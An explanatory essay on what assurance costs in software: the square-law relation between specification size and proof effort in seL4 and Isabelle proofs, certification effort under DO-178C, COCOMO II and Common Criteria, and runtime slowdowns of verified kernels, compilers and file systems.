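In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) tested whether the size of a statement predicts the effort of proving it. They studied 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with about 215,000 lines of proof. Four of the six sets of proofs came from seL4, and the other two were large software proofs from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

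They measured the size of a statement by counting the distinct defined terms in it, then the terms in those definitions, and so on. "Deleting an object preserves the invariants" looks short, but "the invariants" may depend on hundreds of definitions. They measured the size of a proof cumulatively too, adding the lines of every lemma it relies on. Otherwise a two-line corollary of a theorem with a huge proof would seem to have taken little effort.

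Within each of the six sets, proof size grew with the square of statement size. For seL4's invariants, the fit was very good (R² = 0.937). *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on Gernot Heiser's blog microkerneldude, gives an intuitive reason. The work of proving an invariant depends on how much data can affect it and on how much code can change that data. If both double, there are four times as many combinations to check.

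The fit depends on a correction. People often state a lemma in more detail than its proof needs, which inflates the count, so Matichuk and colleagues left out terms whose definitions the proof never used. For one archived proof, about a dialect of Java, *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) reports an R² of 0.35 without this correction and 0.71 with it. But an exact correction requires the finished proof, and by then an estimate is not much use. In their 2017 overview, Klein and colleagues argue that an engineer could get close beforehand by removing whatever is obviously irrelevant.

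Blanchette and colleagues also repeated the analysis on the whole archive of 215 entries. In about half of them, the squared relationship explained less than 50% of the variation or there were too few data to test it. It explained more than 70% in 50 entries, and the best fits were mainly in software verification. Even among those, the coefficient of the squared term ranged 300-fold, from 0.07 to 21.29. Two projects may therefore both fit a squared relationship but require very different amounts of proof effort for statements of the same size.

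The number of lemmas also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each lemma's measurement includes the proofs of all the lemmas it depends on, so thousands of the data points share the same lines of proof.

### What the square law does to a multiplier

If effort is proportional to lines of proof, and lines of proof to the square of statement size S, then

effort = c × S²,

where c depends on the project. A statement ten times as large costs a hundred times as much to prove.

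To turn this into a cost multiplier, we need to know how statements grow with code. The team's 2013 study found that, across the operations seL4 offers to programs, specification length grew almost linearly with the length of the C code, with correlations above 0.9. Suppose that programming effort also grows linearly with code length, and consider a small system that takes 1 person-year to build and 1 to verify.

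| Invented system | Build | Verify | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small system | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten times larger, proved in one piece | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| Ten times larger, in ten independent parts | 10 | 10 | 2 |

In this model, a multiplier of 2 measured on the small system could be right for the large one or off by a factor of more than five, depending on how the large system is built.

The factor of 100 is probably too high for moderate sizes, because the fitted curves also have a constant and a term proportional to S, which matter while S is small. On the curve for the Java proof, going from 100 terms to 1,000 makes the proof about 44 times as long. The 2013 study also counted lines of specification, while the 2015 study counted defined terms, and Klein and colleagues say that a correlation between the two measures still has to be shown. They describe the combined relationship as a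 first indicator, not a way of predicting costs.

Heiser's post lists specification and proof sizes for several systems, which allows a rough check of the square law across them. If the law held everywhere with the same constant, dividing thousands of lines of proof by the square of thousands of lines of specification would give similar values for every system. The result is 6.9 for seL4, 8.3 for SeKVM and 48 for the CertiKOS kernel, all of which people verified by hand. It is 2.7 for Ironclad, whose developers used an automatic prover.

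The size that matters for proof effort is the size of the statement being proved, which can be small or large for the same code. Heiser gives the example of a sorting program, where proving that the output is in order is fairly easy. Also proving that the output contains exactly the original numbers, each as often as before, makes the proof much longer, even though the program is unchanged. This may also explain LOCK, where the team had more software but a much smaller statement to prove.

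### Splitting a system into parts

The bottom row of the table is the encouraging one. If a team can divide a statement of size S into k equal parts and prove each separately, the total effort is k × c × (S/k)², which is the original effort divided by k.

For this to work, the parts have to be independent. The proof of one part may rely on its neighbors' specifications but not on how their code works, and no part may be able to change another's data except through that part's interface. The interfaces between parts also need specifications, which a single-piece system doesn't require. If these made each of the ten specifications 50% longer, verification would take 22.5 person-years instead of 10, and someone would still have to prove that the ten parts together do what the whole system should.

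Some programs can't be divided at all. Heiser thinks this is true of seL4, in which nearly everything is connected to everything else. He defines a microkernel, half joking, as what is left when all the easy bits are gone. The seL4 team did share the proof work among its members, but in a passage that Donaldson (2026) quotes, team members admit that the interfaces between their tasks were "rarely small or stable".

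Heiser and colleagues built LionsOS, an operating system that runs on top of seL4, and they cite the square law as a reason for its design. They split the system into modules that each have one job, as far as possible. The driver for a network card, for example, only translates between that card and a standard interface. It handles the addresses of data packets but has no access to their contents, and a separate module shares the card among programs. seL4 keeps the modules out of one another's memory, so in principle a proof about the driver can ignore all other modules' code.

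The designers also keep each module's specification short by making it less general. They prefer rewriting a small scheduling or traffic rule for each product to writing one that suits every product. They cite the Linux scheduler as a cautionary example, since it grew from about 11,000 lines in 2011 to more than 30,000. This approach is feasible because LionsOS is for devices such as cars and aircraft, whose components are known in advance, and not for laptops. The verification has not yet been done, so the saving is a prediction from the square law and not yet evidence for it.

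### When the software changes

All these figures are for proving a system once. In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that real software has to be changed too often for that to be worthwhile. They wrote that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a significant program if it would then remain stable. But they did not expect a changed version to take any less work to verify than the original.

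Donaldson, who moved from formal verification to automated testing, pairs their objection with an example from seL4. The team added one feature, reply capabilities, which are permissions that let a program answer a message it has received. Updating the proofs took about a person-year, nearly half the effort that went into designing and writing the whole kernel.

A later redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months of proof work. Each edit was small, but together they touched almost every place where the kernel deals with scheduling. They broke several existing invariants and required the new one about the queue of waiting threads. Another scheduler change introduced a quicker way to find the next thread to run. The team expected it to be much less trouble because it used a simple data structure and affected only one place in the code.

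De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore wrong about seL4 on the narrow point. Re-verifying it after reply capabilities were added took about 9% of the 11 person-years spent on the two original correctness proofs, and the team has kept updating the proofs for new features and processors. The critics' broader complaint holds up better. They called programming "discontinuous", and the effort of re-verifying seL4 did depend less on how much code changed than on how many invariants the change disturbed. The seL4 researchers said in a 2015 talk that "Verification is fast, maintenance is forever", and a product that gained a feature like reply capabilities every few months would need a permanent proof team.

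Automatic provers have a different problem with change. With a tool such as Dafny, renaming a variable or reordering some conditions can make a proof fail even though the meaning is the same. Donaldson reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services had this problem with the verified program that decides who may access customers' data, and that it worsened as the code grew until it delayed releases. Even so, *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* concludes that verification can be an effective way to evolve critical older software.

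Several things reduce the work of updating proofs when software changes. Ringer and colleagues describe ways to structure proofs so that fewer break, and tools that quickly find the broken ones and help repair them. AI agents have begun to do some of this repair. A proof can also survive a large change if its authors planned for it, as when Leroy adapted CompCert to a second processor in weeks.

Reuse between projects is limited. In the archive that Blanchette and colleagues studied, 106 of the 215 entries neither used another entry nor supplied one. The most popular entry, a general library for collections such as sets and maps, had nine users. Some of the theories that come with Isabelle, which its developers wrote for others to build on, had up to twenty. Proofs seem to be reused mainly when someone has worked to make them general. A large share of seL4's cost went into tools and libraries,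 and a later project saves that money only if its problem is similar enough to use them.

### How far the data reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one group. The nine projects behind the linear formula are all parts of the seL4 work, as are four of the six sets behind the square law. Daniel Matichuk, who led the 2015 study, also helped test its result on the wider archive. Every proof in the three studies is in Isabelle. Heiser finds it plausible that automatic provers follow a square law too, but says this isn't guaranteed.

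Better tools could also change the constant. Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, built a language for automating routine proof steps and found that it reduced the size and effort of seL4 proofs for a given specification. If such tools cut effort fivefold, they would help a project of fixed size a great deal. But if the square law still held, a specification a little more than twice as large would take as much effort with the tools as the original did without them.

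The statistics hardly cover maintenance, because the team deliberately limited its analysis to the first development of each proof. Outside the group, *Code to Qed, the Project Manager's Guide to Proof Engineering* (2024) proposes a way to estimate proof effort without records from similar projects, but it was tested on only one small kernel. seL4, which supplied most of the data for the square law, has only about 10,000 lines of C, so applying the law to a program of a million lines would mean extrapolating to a system a hundred times larger.

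## Certification records: what safety and security approval adds

Certified software is far more common than proved software. Every modern airliner depends on it, but the companies that write it rarely publish what they spend, so outsiders rely on productivity ranges, surveys, cost models and rules of thumb. The resulting estimates of the extra effort for the most critical software range from 26% to a factor of eight, and some claims about the Space Shuttle go much higher. *Safe Software* (Wong, Demel and colleagues, 2011) found plenty of safety standards but no consensus on how to achieve safety cost-effectively.

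### How the levels work

The main standard for software in civil aircraft, DO-178C, has five levels, based on what would happen if the software failed. A failure at level A could destroy the aircraft and kill the people aboard, while one at level E would have no effect on safety. The standard sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, fewer than 30 for D and none for E. The European regulator's guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), allows other methods if they are equally safe, but a company that chooses DO-178C must meet every objective for the software's level and keep records to show it.

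Most of the objectives concern checking the software rather than writing it. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that exercise it. At the higher levels, someone other than the author has to do much of the checking. The tests also have to be more thorough. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground and either its wheels are turning or the pilot has pressed an override. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program, and a single test may be enough for this rule. At level B the rule must come out both ways, which takes two tests. At level A the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four:

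| On the ground | Wheels turning | Override pressed | Reverse thrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| No | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | No | Blocked |
| Yes | No | Yes | Allowed |

The first two rows differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, the first and third only in the wheels, and the last two only in the override. Engineers call this modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC.

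The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. According to seL4's page on certification, developers need formal models only from EAL6 upwards. At EAL7 they must formally model the security policy, functions and design, and formally show that the three correspond. The step from design to code can still be informal, as it was for LOCK. seL4's proof covers that step too, but it wouldn't earn a certificate by itself, because the standard also requires tests, later support for the product and a vulnerability assessment.

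Aircraft makers cannot choose a lower level to save money, because the hazard assessment sets the minimum. Sellers of security products usually choose the EAL themselves, and can decide that a higher one isn't worth the expense.

### Which of this work developers would do anyway

Work that a careful company would do without the standard should not count as a cost of certification. The best evidence on this is a survey reported in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999). It received 300 responses from people at American companies who developed or approved software under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard. Respondents reported how expensive several activities were and how much of each their company would do if nobody required it.

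| Activity | Called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive | Would do as much or almost as much without the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| MC/DC tests (level A only) | 74.5% | 24% |
| Tracing requirements | 55% | 66% |
| Checking by a second person | 48% | 58.5% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 73% |

Most respondents would have carried on much as before with everything except MC/DC. MC/DC was the most expensive of the four, and 71% of respondents with level A experience said it had never or only rarely revealed an error. Still, 21 people reported that it had revealed a safety-critical error, and one respondent said the errors it caught were rare but the hardest to find.

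Some of the paperwork looks like pure overhead. Forty percent of respondents said they had produced at least some documents only for certification, and 55% said they had been required to update documents near the end of a project when this made no difference to safety or maintenance. Even so, two-thirds did not consider the standard's documentation requirements excessive.

These are opinions about cost, and Hayhurst and colleagues had no financial records to check them against. People with more experience of the standard attributed less cost to independent checking, and companies with many approvals attributed less to quality assurance. A company's first certificate is evidently its most expensive, much as the first proof of seL4 was.

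A company pays again when it changes approved software. Under EASA's guidance, it can reuse the software unmodified if the software's level is high enough for the new aircraft. If it modifies the software, engineers must work out what the change could affect and repeat the necessary checks.

### Aircraft software: eight times the effort, or less than twice?

*Cost of highly safety critical software* (Koopman, 2018) reproduces productivity figures from a report by Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organization, on the cost of certifying flight-critical radio equipment. The report labels the figures "industry experience". The last column of the table below compares the slow end of each range with level D's slow end, and the fast end with level D's fast end.

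| Level | Effect of a failure | Lines of code a day | Effort per line compared with level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3–12 | 5.3–8.3 times |
| B | Hazardous | 8–20 | 3.1–3.2 times |
| C | Major | 15–40 | 1.6–1.7 times |
| D | Minor | 25–64 | 1 |

A 10,000-line program would take between 833 and 3,333 working days at level A and between 156 and 400 at level D. The ranges are so wide that a fast level A team needs only about twice as long as a slow level D team.

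As a rule of thumb, the engineering firm Solcept expects software at the car industry's two lowest safety levels to take 125 to 500 hours per thousand lines, or 16 to 64 lines in an eight-hour day. That range fits the lower half of this table.

*DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, by the certification consultant Vance Hilderman, gives much smaller cost increases from level to level. Hilderman estimates that level D costs 15% more than good financial or consumer software, and that level C takes 35% more effort than level D. He says level B adds little because tests of the detailed requirements at level C already exercise 80–90% or more of the branches in the code, and that software for level A costs only slightly more than for level B. On these figures, level A would cost well under twice as much as level D.

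He also states that DO-178C raises initial software costs by 25–40%, which is hard to reconcile with his increments. A 15% increase followed by a 35% increase raises costs by about 55% at level C, before the additions for levels B and A. The 25–40% figure might be an average over projects at all levels, but he doesn't explain it.

The baseline explains some of the disagreement, because Hilderman starts from software that a disciplined company has already planned, reviewed and tested, which keeps his percentages low. But it can't explain why the two accounts differ so much on the ratio of level A to level D, since both include those levels. A more likely explanation is that level A programs are also harder to write. Software that flies an aircraft has tight timing limits and difficult mathematics, while much level D software does simpler jobs. Lines per day at each level therefore reflect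 the kind of program as well as the standard. Hilderman comes closer to estimating the effect of moving the same program up a level.

He also has a reason to prefer low figures, because his company sells training and advice to firms wondering whether they can afford certification. Companies that bid for certified work have the opposite incentive when asked about their productivity. Koopman notes that the Eurocontrol report also contains less pessimistic cost models.

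Koopman offers a baseline that may be more useful than level D. In his experience, well-run, experienced teams can write solid embedded software (software built into a device) at up to 16 lines a day if a failure would be serious but wouldn't kill anyone. Compared with that rate, the Eurocontrol range for level A gives a multiplier of 1.3 to 5.3.

### The reliability factor in COCOMO II

COCOMO II, a widely used cost model, tries to separate the influences that lines per day mix together. It estimates a project's effort from its size and then multiplies the result by 17 factors, one of which is required reliability. The USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) gives its values in the model's manual:

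| Result of a failure | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 |
| Low, easily recoverable losses | 0.92 |
| Moderate, easily recoverable losses | 1.00 |
| High financial loss | 1.10 |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 |

A project that would normally take 100 person-months takes 126 if a failure could kill someone. Effort increases by a factor of 1.54 across the full range, from projects where a failure would be an inconvenience to those where it could be fatal. These values come from calibrating the model on real projects, so they are better grounded than a consultant's percentages.

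But 26% is the effect of reliability alone, and certification usually changes other things too. Documentation has a separate factor of up to 1.23, for a project with far more documents than it needs. Multiplying that by the 1.26 for reliability gives 1.55, which happens to be the figure that Hilderman's increments imply for level C. Complexity has another factor, of up to 1.74. The top reliability rating also covers every program that could kill, whether it controls a single medical pump or an airliner, regardless of which certificate the maker needs.

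Disciplined development can offset the extra effort. Benediktsson, Hunter and McGettrick (2001), in *Processes for Software in Safety Critical Systems*, used COCOMO II to calculate that each step up a five-level scale of process maturity saves 7–10% of the effort on a 100,000-line project. By the same formula, moving from level 2 to level 5 divides the effort by 1.24, which almost cancels the 1.26 multiplier for software whose failure could risk lives.

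Ganssle (2012), in *The Cost of Quality*, reports a similar result from another paper by Benediktsson. Software at the second-highest level of IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, takes about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product, yet a very mature organization can build it for no more than the ordinary product costs. Ganssle calls this "pretty stunning", but the comparison is between safe software from a mature organization and ordinary software from an immature one. The mature organization would also build ordinary software for less. Because the model multiplies the factors for safety and maturity, the mature organization's safe software would still take about 1.7 times the effort of its ordinary software.

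The saving would count as a benefit of certification if the standards made companies more disciplined. Benediktsson and colleagues had discouraging data on whether they do, from industrial trials of a scheme for rating development processes. They proposed a minimum process rating for each safety level. On projects whose failure could threaten lives, 42% of the processes assessed fell two or more grades below the proposed minimum.

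### Did NASA pay 100 times as much?

Yudkowsky's list of comparisons included a far larger multiplier, 100 times the usual cost per line for NASA's almost bug-free code. The best-known example of such code is the Space Shuttle's flight software. In 1996, Fishman's *They Write the Right Stuff* described the group responsible for it, which had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year for a program of 420,000 lines. The last 11 versions had 17 known errors in total, and Fishman put the number in a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000.

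The group wrote very detailed specifications. Those for a satellite navigation upgrade that changed 6,366 lines of code ran to 2,500 pages. A separate team of testers competed with the programmers to find errors. Whenever anyone found an error, the group also looked for the flaw in its methods that had let it through.

Fishman calls the group one of the most expensive in the country per line, but he gives no ratio. His figures work out to $83 per line per year. Cook (2009), in *Maybe NASA could use some buggy software*, repeats a rumor that Shuttle software cost $1,500 per line to develop. That would equal about 18 years of spending at the 1996 rate, and the group's records went back almost 20 years, so the rumor is believable as the total NASA had spent on the program by then.

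In *Toyota's Expensive Software*, Ganssle puts commercial firmware (the software inside devices) at $20 to $40 a line from first specification to shipping. The $1,500 figure is 38 to 75 times as much. Adjusting for inflation would raise that multiple, because Ganssle's prices are more recent. But the $1,500 seems to include two decades of upgrades and maintenance, which Ganssle's prices leave out, and removing them would lower the multiple.

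The multiplier could reach 100 if we counted only new and changed lines. At $2,000 to $4,000 per line, $35 million would pay for 8,750 to 17,500 lines a year, or roughly one to three upgrades the size of the satellite navigation change. That output is plausible, but Fishman doesn't say how much the group produced each year. The Shuttle data support a multiplier in the tens and leave 100 possible.

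The space shuttle's software is a poor guide to what reliability has to cost, because NASA was the only customer, the program flew one type of spacecraft, and, as Fishman notes, money was not the critical constraint. Ganssle estimates that the best aircraft software, which also has to keep people alive, costs only twice as much as ordinary firmware, even under an assumption he considers pessimistic.

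### Security: $1,000 a line and the experts' estimates

The seL4 team compared its costs with $1,000 a line, an industry rule of thumb for certification at EAL6, one level below the top. That is 25 to 50 times Ganssle's price per line for commercial firmware and more than twice what the seL4 team spent per line, including proof and tools. Trustworthy Systems calculates that a kernel the size of seL4 would cost around $8.7 million at $1,000 a line.

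The $1,000 figure is weak evidence, however, because it is a rule of thumb, not tied to a project that anyone can examine. It is unclear whether it includes the cost of writing the software. The seL4 group also had an interest in quoting it, since it makes their proof look cheap. The price wouldn't apply equally to all software, because products certified at this level tend to be small kernels, which spread their fixed costs over few lines.

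COCOMO II has no factor for security. Elaine Venson, Barry Boehm and Bradford Clark have been working on one for its successor. In an early step, *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs* (Boehm and Venson, 2020) asked 17 security specialists to estimate how much more effort a project takes at the highest level of security practice than at the lowest. Fourteen of them also took part in a second round after seeing a summary of everyone's answers.

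| Work | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Coding and tools | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| Testing and review | 1.75 times | 2.6 times |
| All three, multiplied | 3.7 times | 10.3 times |

A few very high answers pull the means far above the medians, and multiplying three means together magnifies the effect. The median is the better summary, but the multiplier is still uncertain if it could be 4 or 10 depending on the choice of average. The specialists also expected security features to add code, with a median estimate of 67.5% more at the highest level. If effort grows in proportion to program size, the combined multiplier is about 6.

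The scale starts from a low baseline, where a team tests for security when it happens to think of it and does no threat modeling (listing how attackers might get in). At the top, specialists devise new attacks and try them on the product, but no proof is required. The figures are estimates, not measurements, and Boehm and Venson planned to combine them with data from real projects to build a model.

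### What a certificate shows

Most of the evidence for a certificate is about how people built and checked a program, while a proof is about what the program does. Before the 1999 survey, engineers at a workshop worried that a company could meet every quality assurance objective in the aviation standard without producing a quality product. Hayhurst and colleagues nevertheless found strong support for those objectives among the people who had to meet them.

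Standards rely on process because the property people want is often impossible to measure. At the top level of IEC 61508, a system that runs continuously should have at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. No one can test a program for that long, so the standard lists development practices, from coding rules at the lowest level to formal proofs at the highest, and people infer from their use that failures will be rare.

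Aviation's safety record suggests that this often works. Ganssle wrote in *Expensive Software* that people generally believed defective firmware had never killed anyone in a commercial aircraft. But software is only one reason for that record. Hilderman points out that a level A system must be 100 times as reliable as a level B system, and that most of the improvement has to come from duplicate hardware.

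A certificate also offers little protection against a wrong specification. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, the control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software was doing what its designers had specified, so more tests against the same requirements would have passed.

### Buyers who would not pay

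Aircraft makers pay for certification because they can't sell an airliner without it. Many buyers who have had a choice have turned down the highest levels of certification.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX machines, aiming for A1, the grade that LOCK also sought. The kernel ran well enough for its developers to do much of their own work on it, but Digital canceled it in 1990, before release. The company expected few buyers, export controls would have restricted sales, and the kernel lacked network features that customers were used to. The cancellation shows that a finished, highly secure product could fail to find a market, but not how much extra customers would have paid for one that did everything they needed.

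Common Criteria certification has also moved away from high levels. The participating countries used to recognize one another's certificates up to EAL4, but since 2014 they have generally done so only up to EAL2, unless the product follows a jointly written set of requirements for its type. A company that pays for EAL6 may therefore get little credit for it abroad. Because governments reduced the value of high-level certificates, price alone does not explain the low demand for them. Makers of chips for bank cards and passports still routinely pay for EAL5 or higher because the banks and governments that buy the chips require it.

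Even NASA doubted whether independent software checks were worth paying for. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, it hired an independent team to check the Shuttle's flight software, partly on the advice of an expert committee. The team cost $3.2 million a year, about 9% of the programming group's budget as Fishman later reported it. According to the National Academies, the Shuttle program then decided to eliminate the independent checks, and NASA asked another committee whether they should continue. Cook quotes Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who had worked there, as saying that NASA "might be better off with buggy software". The argument was that NASA could fly more missions for the same money and accept that some would fail.

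Solcept expects that making existing software safe takes almost as much effort as building safe software from the start, because engineers usually have to restructure the program to meet the safety requirements. A company that puts off the safety work until a customer or regulator insists on it may therefore pay for much of the development twice.

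## Speed tests: how much slower assured software runs

Proofs and certificates make software more expensive to develop. If the software also runs more slowly than an ordinary program would, its users are affected too. This slowdown is the closest thing in software to Leike's performance tax, and it is easier to measure than effort because engineers can run two programs on the same machine and compare the times.

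Assurance can slow a program in two ways. Take some code that adds up the first n numbers in an array called a:

```
total = 0
for i from 0 to n - 1:
    total = total + a[i]
```

If n is larger than the array, the program reads whatever comes next in memory, which could be someone's password. A run-time check can prevent this by comparing i with the array's length before every read. If there are a million numbers, the check runs a million times whenever anyone uses the program. Alternatively, a programmer can prove that n never exceeds the array's length, which takes effort once and adds nothing to the running program.

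A proof can still reduce speed indirectly. Fast code tends to be complicated, and complicated code is hard to prove correct, so a team may settle for a slower design with an easier proof.

### Kernels and operating systems

The seL4 team aimed to come within 10% of the speed of the fastest kernels of the time, according to seL4's *Performance* page. The usual test measures how long the kernel takes to pass a message from one program to another. On a microkernel, device drivers and file systems run as separate programs, so slow message passing slows almost everything.

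Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) compared the seL4 kernel with OKL4, an unverified kernel from the same family, on the same type of ARM processor. A one-way message took 224 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on OKL4, so seL4 was 9% slower and just met its target. OKL4's developers had hand-written the code for sending such messages in assembly language, and their plain C version took 756 cycles. But the 224 cycles were for seL4's fast path, which was not yet verified in 2009, although most of the kernel was. The team later proved the fast path correct. For 2013, Trustworthy Systems' *Microkernel Performance Metrics* lists 188 cycles on a processor of the same type and speed, 9% fewer than OKL4's 206.

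The seL4 project now says that its kernel outperforms every other microkernel by a factor of 2 to 10 on key benchmarks. The project ran most of the supporting tests itself, but Heiser and colleagues quote another group's measurements, in which a message and its reply took 986 cycles on seL4, 2,717 on Fiasco.OC and 8,157 on Google's Zircon. *safeL4* (2026), a paper about a competing design, also describes seL4 as the kernel with the fastest message passing. The designers of seL4 worked hard on speed for its own sake, so these results don't mean that the proof made the kernel fast, only that it didn't prevent the kernel from being fast.

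The proof restricted the kernel in ways that a message test doesn't measure. A shorter version of the 2009 paper, also titled *seL4*, explains that the team verified only a single-processor version to avoid the difficulties of concurrency. For the same reason, the kernel mostly ignores signals from devices while it is running. Some operations, such as deleting an object, can take a long time, so the team added a few points at which the kernel checks for waiting signals and, if there are any, stops the operation and restarts it afterwards.

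LionsOS is a whole operating system designed to be proved correct. Most of it is still unproved, so its speed tests show how the simple, modular design affects performance. Heiser and colleagues sent network packets to LionsOS and Linux, and each system sent them straight back. On one core of an ARM chip, Linux peaked at about 500 megabits a second, with the core fully busy. LionsOS reached the network card's limit of 1,000 megabits a second with about a third of the core still idle, and its replies arrived three to ten times faster. On an Intel machine with a 10-gigabit card, LionsOS again kept up, while Linux ran out of processor time at 4 gigabits a second.

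LionsOS did worse at reading many small files. It doesn't cache the contents of directories, so it was slower than Linux once a program opened more than five files, and it took far longer to close them. Heiser and colleagues attribute the good network results to simple components, which are mostly straight-line code. A general-purpose system designed to be verified could not be simplified as far, so it might not have the same advantage.

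### Compilers and file systems

The programs that CompCert compiles show the largest slowdown from proof in these tests. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the current version of CompCert with GCC, an unverified compiler, with optimization on in both. The table inverts the paper's ratios, so each figure is the running time of the CompCert version of a program divided by that of the GCC version.

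| Program | Task | CompCert run time (GCC = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 29 small test programs, average | Mixed | 1.26 |
| SQLite | Database | 1.01 |
| Zstd | Compression | 1.39 |
| NAB | Molecular modeling | 1.52 |
| LBM | Fluid simulation | 1.54 |
| TeaLeaf | Heat conduction | 1.59 |
| Neutron | Particle transport | 2.19 |

The figures for the six named programs come from single runs, so small differences mean little. The general pattern is still believable, because simulations of this kind spend much of their time in loops and, according to the CompCert manual, the compiler lacks aggressive loop optimizations and does worse on matrix calculations. The slowdown in the manual's summary is smaller, about 10% compared with GCC at its first optimization level.

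CompCert lacks these optimizations partly because each one needs a proof. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) describe an example from nuclear reactor control software, which copies many small pieces of data. CompCert treated each copy as a single operation that it could not optimize, and left the final translation to unverified code. Berard and Kreckel extended a variant of the compiler to merge neighboring copies and move more bytes at a time, and they proved the new steps correct. This improved the generated code and made the trusted base smaller.

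AI agents may make such work cheaper. Wang and colleagues gave one 24 hours to speed up CompCert's output without breaking the correctness theorem. The programs it compiled then took 11.7% less time on the 29 small tests, partly because the agent had added loop optimizations with their proofs. That would reduce the gap with GCC from 26% to about 11%. The agent tuned its changes on the same programs, however, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, and the modified compiler took about twice as long as the original to compile a program. (Proved optimizations can be slow to run in themselves: *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) found them slower than unproved ones whose output a checker inspects.)

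Whether CompCert's code is slow depends on how its users would otherwise compile their software. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (2021) notes that avionics developers often turn off almost all compiler optimizations to make certification easier. CompCert's code runs about twice as fast as unoptimized GCC code, so these developers would gain speed by using it. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation*, a sales page for CompCert, quotes a customer whose worst-case processor load was about 28% lower than with a conventional compiler. The 2021 paper adds that CompCert's moderate level of optimization discourages people with less critical software from using it, as Leike would expect in a competitive market.

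The Cogent file systems moved data about as fast as the hand-written C versions, but with roughly twice the processor load. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* attributes this partly to the generated C code, which copies data unnecessarily. The Cogent team had expected the ordinary C compiler to remove these copies, but it didn't. The tax is about 100% by Leike's formula, because the verified version needs twice the computing for the same throughput, although someone whose processor is mostly idle would hardly notice.

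The seL4 team decided against generating its C code automatically from the Haskell prototype, because doing so would have removed most chances to fine-tune the kernel. The team wrote the C by hand and had to prove it by hand too. Cogent's users avoid that work, but their programs use more processor time, so Cogent has a lower development tax and a higher performance tax than seL4.

### How a proof can make software faster

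Careful programmers add checks for things that should never happen. If a proof shows that one of these things can't happen, they can delete the check for it.

seL4 has a special thread that runs when there is nothing else to do. The team proved that this thread is always in its idle state, so code that deals with it needn't test whether it is waiting for something. A bigger saving comes when the kernel reuses a block of memory. It must be certain that nothing anywhere in the system still refers to that block, which would normally mean a long search. Because of several proved facts about how the kernel keeps its records, a quick comparison of two pointers is enough.

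In *Code optimizations using formally verified properties*, Shi, Blackham and Heiser (2013) gave the compiler facts from the seL4 proof. A compiler normally has to allow for every case the code seems to permit, and the proved facts rule some of them out. The kernel's average performance improved by up to 28%, and a version of Linux running on top of it improved by 6–16%. The baseline was the same verified kernel compiled in the usual way, so the gains came from using the proof rather than from a change in design.

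Proofs also let engineers attempt optimizations that would otherwise be too risky. For example, *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that the verified program controlling access to Amazon customers' data achieved a threefold performance improvement over the program it replaced. Some of that improvement probably came from rewriting old code, which can speed up a program even without a proof.

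### Checks and barriers at run time

Some protective checks slow programs very little. *Memory Simulations, Security and Optimization in a Verified Compiler* (2023) measured two that defend against attackers who overwrite a function's return address, the record of where the program should continue when the function ends. A stack canary is a secret value stored near that address, and the program stops if the value has changed. Canaries slowed programs by 5% when every function had one, and by less than 1% when only the vulnerable functions did. Pointer authentication, in which the processor signs the address and later checks the signature, slowed programs by about 1% on an Apple M1 chip.

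The slowdown from bounds checks, like the one in the array example, is harder to isolate. Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors, inserts these checks wherever the compiler can't tell that an access is safe. *Asterinas* (2025) describes a Rust kernel that averaged 1.08 times Linux's score in a standard set of tests. Asterinas lacks some Linux features that take time to run, such as the one that slows network traffic when a connection is congested, so the result doesn't show that checks make a kernel faster. It only suggests that any slowdown from the checks was small enough for other differences to offset it.

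Barriers between programs used to slow software down considerably. SawMill, a project from around 2000, split Linux into parts isolated by a microkernel and lost about 18% of file-system throughput. LionsOS has many more such barriers, and crossing one on seL4 takes 400 to 600 cycles. At 500 cycles each, 200,000 crossings a second would use a tenth of a 1 GHz core. In practice, a component often handles many packets each time it runs, so it crosses less often. Heiser and colleagues estimated that LionsOS would perform only slightly better if crossings took no time.

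Sometimes a new protection mechanism is faster than the old one. A program normally reaches the network card through the kernel, which checks each request. *CAPIO* (2025) lets the program use the card directly but restricts which parts of the device it can touch. With CAPIO, the slowest replies arrived sooner than with FreeBSD, a conventional operating system, though the advantage shrank for packets over 300 bytes. Both systems had protection, so the test doesn't measure how much either one slows a program compared with no protection.

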